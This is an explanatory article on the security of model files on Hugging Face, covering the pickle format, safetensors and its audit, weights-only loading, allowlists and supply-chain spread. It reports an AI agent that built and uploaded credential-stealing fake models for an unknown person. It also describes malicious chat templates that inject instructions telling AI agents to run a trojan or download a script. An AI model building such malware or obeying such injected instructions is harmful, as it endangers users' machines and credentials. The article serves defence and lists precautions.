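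Hugging Face's pickle guide is outdated. It still describes safetensors as an experiment and understates what ClamAV now covers. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, says the program can now detect dangerous code in common model formats, including pickle.

### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file has three parts, according to the format's documentation on docs.rs. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which is JSON text listing each array's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers in the arrays fill the rest of the file.

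The table shows a complete file of 70 bytes, which stores one array, "w", containing two numbers.

| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 54 | The header is 54 bytes long |
| 9–62 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` | "w" is a row of two 32-bit numbers, which take up the first eight bytes of the data |
| 63–70 | 0.5 and 2.0 | The numbers, at four bytes each |

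A real model has the same layout with many more arrays. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows part of the header for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One entry describes an array of 768 numbers of 32 bits (4 bytes) each, with start and end positions 3,072 bytes apart, exactly the space the numbers need. A loader can use the same calculation to reject a file whose header doesn't match its data.

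The loader reads a length and a list from the file, then copies numbers into memory. Unlike the pickle machine, it never looks up a function by a name in the file and calls it, so an array named `print` would load as an array with that name.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) points out that safetensors files cannot store a model's architecture or any code. This makes them safer than pickles, but the program that loads the weights must get the architecture from somewhere else. Usually a library already contains the code for it and needs only a small configuration file. For an unusual architecture, the code may come from Python files in the model's repository, which can be as dangerous as a pickle.

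Hugging Face also offers a tool that converts PyTorch models and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. Anyone can run it on any public repository. Casey, Damian and colleagues studied more than 43,000 of these proposals and found that most developers ignored them. Some developers who adopted the format reported loading errors or worse performance after conversion.

By April 2026, safetensors was the Hub's default format, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The company handed the project to the foundation and said it was working with the PyTorch team to use safetensors within PyTorch.

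### What the security audit covered

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. Two consultants reviewed its Rust code and Python interface over five days in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten problems, none of high severity.

The most notable problem was that a file could contain extra data after its last array. An attacker could use this to make a file valid in two formats, so that two programs would read different models from it. The rules on docs.rs now require the arrays to fill the data part without gaps, and a later version of the code there includes an error for files that break this rule.

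Another finding was that the tool for converting PyTorch models could run an attacker's code. Conversion can involve loading the original pickle, so even if the converted file is safe, anyone converting an untrusted model needs the same isolation as someone loading it.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that a five-day review found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. A review that short can't support the headline's claim, and the article itself acknowledges that nobody can prove a program has no flaws. The auditors rated the library's memory safety as strong but its checking of input data as weak. The design of safetensors is a better argument for using it, because it gives an attacker far less to exploit than pickle does. Neither the design nor the audit covers the other files in a model's repository.

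### Weights-only loading

Many models still exist only as pickles. For these, PyTorch has offered weights-only loading since version 1.13, released in 2022. The loader still processes the pickle's opcodes, but it checks each function named in the file against a short allowlist. If a function is not on the list, loading stops with an error before the function can run.

PyTorch 2.6 made restricted loading the default. Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024, but PyTorch released version 2.6 in January 2025. Users of older versions have to turn the protection on themselves.

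The restricted loader can have flaws of its own. A flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-32434 let a crafted file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with weights-only loading turned on. Version 2.6 fixed it, but another flaw in weights-only loading, CVE-2026-24747, followed in 2026, so users should install the current release rather than stop at 2.6.

A more common problem is that the allowlist blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and could trace the models in 1,426 of them. In 219 of those, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that weights-only loading does not permit. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

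Only 36 functions caused all the rejections, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy. Users can add functions to the allowlist, but they have to judge for themselves whether an attacker could misuse them. Some library makers avoid the problem by turning the protection off. Flair does this for its own models, including the popular name-finding model described earlier, so anyone who calls its loading function loses PyTorch's protection without choosing to.

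### An allowlist for each library

PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues published in August 2025, replaces the single allowlist with one for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out the types of object its models contain and the functions needed to rebuild them. When someone loads a model made with that library, PickleBall permits only those types and functions. It can load the flair model this way.

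In the team's test, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 files in the malicious group, including the mislabeled one that had no payload. Checking the functions added about 2.6% to loading time.

PickleBall failed to load a fifth of the harmless models in its test set, but the best existing loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall did. Weights-only loading rejects 15.4% of repositories, but that figure comes from a different sample, so it is not directly comparable with PickleBall's failure rate. Qin and colleagues note that 36 of the 51 models PickleBall could not load were YOLO models, which use functions such as `getattr`.

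An allowlist also can't stop an attacker from misusing the functions it permits. Kellas and colleagues claim only that PickleBall makes attacks harder, because the attacker must build them from code that the library needs anyway. Trail of Bits offers similar protection in Fickling, which can enforce its machine-learning allowlist during loading with one added line of code.

### How much pickle is left

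Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%) created between July 2025 and June 2026. Both teams looked at repositories with at least about 1,000 downloads a month, but the second survey covered only those created in that period, so the difference does not by itself show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year.

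The two surveys do not support that conclusion, because they covered repositories of different ages. The 2025 survey covered every popular repository, including models uploaded before safetensors existed. Qin and colleagues left out anything created before July 2025. An old pickle model that still gets a million downloads a month counts toward the 44.9% but not the 9.3%.

If all 16,661 repositories in the March 2025 survey had stayed popular and the 10,023 newer ones had joined them, a rough calculation puts the share of the combined set containing pickle at about 32%, even though only 9.3% of the newer repositories contained it.

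The teams also identified pickles differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions, while Qin and colleagues also excluded suspect files that turned out not to need pickle. Measuring a real change would require repeating the same survey of all popular repositories at least a year later, or surveying repositories that were new in an earlier year.

The 9.3% figure shows that most new popular repositories contain no pickle, as expected now that safetensors is the default. Older pickle models will take longer to fall out of use. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles, and monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising.

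### Attacks that need no pickle

Two cases from November 2026 show how attackers can use a model repository without a pickle. JFrog reported one of them on November 24. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an account uploaded a fake version of the language model Llama whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights.

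Hugging Face's Transformers library has an option, `trust_remote_code`, for models that need their own code. The fake model's configuration file directed the library to Python files in the model's repository. Anyone who loaded the model with that option on would have run the attacker's program, which collected passwords and access keys from the machine.

The first fake model also contained two malicious pickles, which current versions of PyTorch would have blocked. The second, uploaded five hours later, had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to check. Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

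JFrog was highly confident that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the models for an unidentified person. The agent ran the first payload on its own machine and exposed its keys. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no outside victim. Only two of the repositories posed as usable models. Nine were technical tests, and the names of the other two suggest they were for stolen data.

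Leaving the custom-code option off would have stopped those Python files, but this safeguard has had flaws too. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, another Hugging Face library. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

The other November case involved GGUF, a format for language models that people run on their own computers. Like safetensors, GGUF stores data rather than instructions for rebuilding objects. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious GGUF models, downloaded 2,428 times in total.

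These models had malicious chat templates. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. In the larger of the two campaigns, the attacker hid a Windows remote access trojan in a part of the file that loaders ignore. The attacker also added an instruction to the template for the model to begin its answers with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. In the other campaign, when the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

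Loading these files did not run the malware. A person had to copy the command, or an agent with access to the machine had to follow the instruction. Despite the article's headline, the 2,428 downloads are therefore an even poorer measure of the number of victims than downloads of a malicious pickle would be.

Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF models. The five malicious models were about 1 in 45,000 of these, a rate that can't be used to estimate how many malicious pickles were on the site. Faisal adds that Hugging Face disabled the five models, but a copy of one remained on Ollama, another service for sharing models.

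Safetensors would have prevented only part of this attack. Its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but safetensors models also come with chat templates, in a separate file.

### How one model reaches many systems

Converting a model to safetensors does not remove the original pickle. Owners often keep it for older software, and in March 2025 repositories with both formats were downloaded 1.7 billion times a month. Transformers loads the safetensors copy by default, but another program may still request the pickle by name. A defender has to check which file a program loads, not just whether a safetensors copy is available.

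Developers also build software and new models on existing models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged. Of these, 3,757 (22.1%) were named in the code of at least one open-source project. The flagged models had 419 fine-tuned descendants and were referenced in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications on the Hub.

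Many of these models are probably harmless, given the false-alarm rates described earlier. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. The study shows how far a malicious model could spread if it became popular, but it doesn't measure how far any has spread. The recurring code patterns it examined also showed no sign that developers verified where a model came from.

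Fine-tuning usually saves a new file, so a payload in the original model would not necessarily carry over to the fine-tuned model. It would still have run on the computer used for fine-tuning. An attacker with control of that computer could alter the new model or steal the key needed to publish under the computer owner's name.

A repository's popularity is weak evidence that it can be trusted. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 had likes from 667 accounts, and Claw Times reports that most of those accounts appeared to be automatically generated. A cryptographic signature is better evidence of who made an upload, but Hugging Face's pickle guide warns that a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety.

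### Matching precautions to risks

No single precaution covers all these attacks. The table lists the main ones.

| Precaution | Risk it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Load the safetensors copy, not the pickle beside it | Code in a pickle | Python files and chat templates |
| Keep weights-only loading on, in a current version of PyTorch | Code in a pickle that has no safe copy | Flaws in the loader, and libraries that turn it off |
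| Leave custom code off, or read the Python files first | Code in files that accompany a model | Flaws in the library's safeguard |
| Fix the exact version of a repository to download | Later changes to a model that was harmless at first | Models that were malicious from the start |
| Check the publisher's signature | Impostors | A publisher whose account or computer an attacker controls |
| Approve commands by hand and limit what agents can do | Malicious instructions in chat templates | Code that runs during loading |
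| Load models on an isolated machine without passwords or keys | Theft by any payload that runs there | Harm after the model moves to another machine |

Pinning the model version would have helped early users of the GGUF models with the hidden trojan, because the attacker uploaded them with ordinary templates and changed the templates days later.

Isolation should include limits on outgoing connections. The program in JFrog's case sent the data it collected to a repository on Hugging Face, a site that a company using the Hub would normally allow connections to. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.
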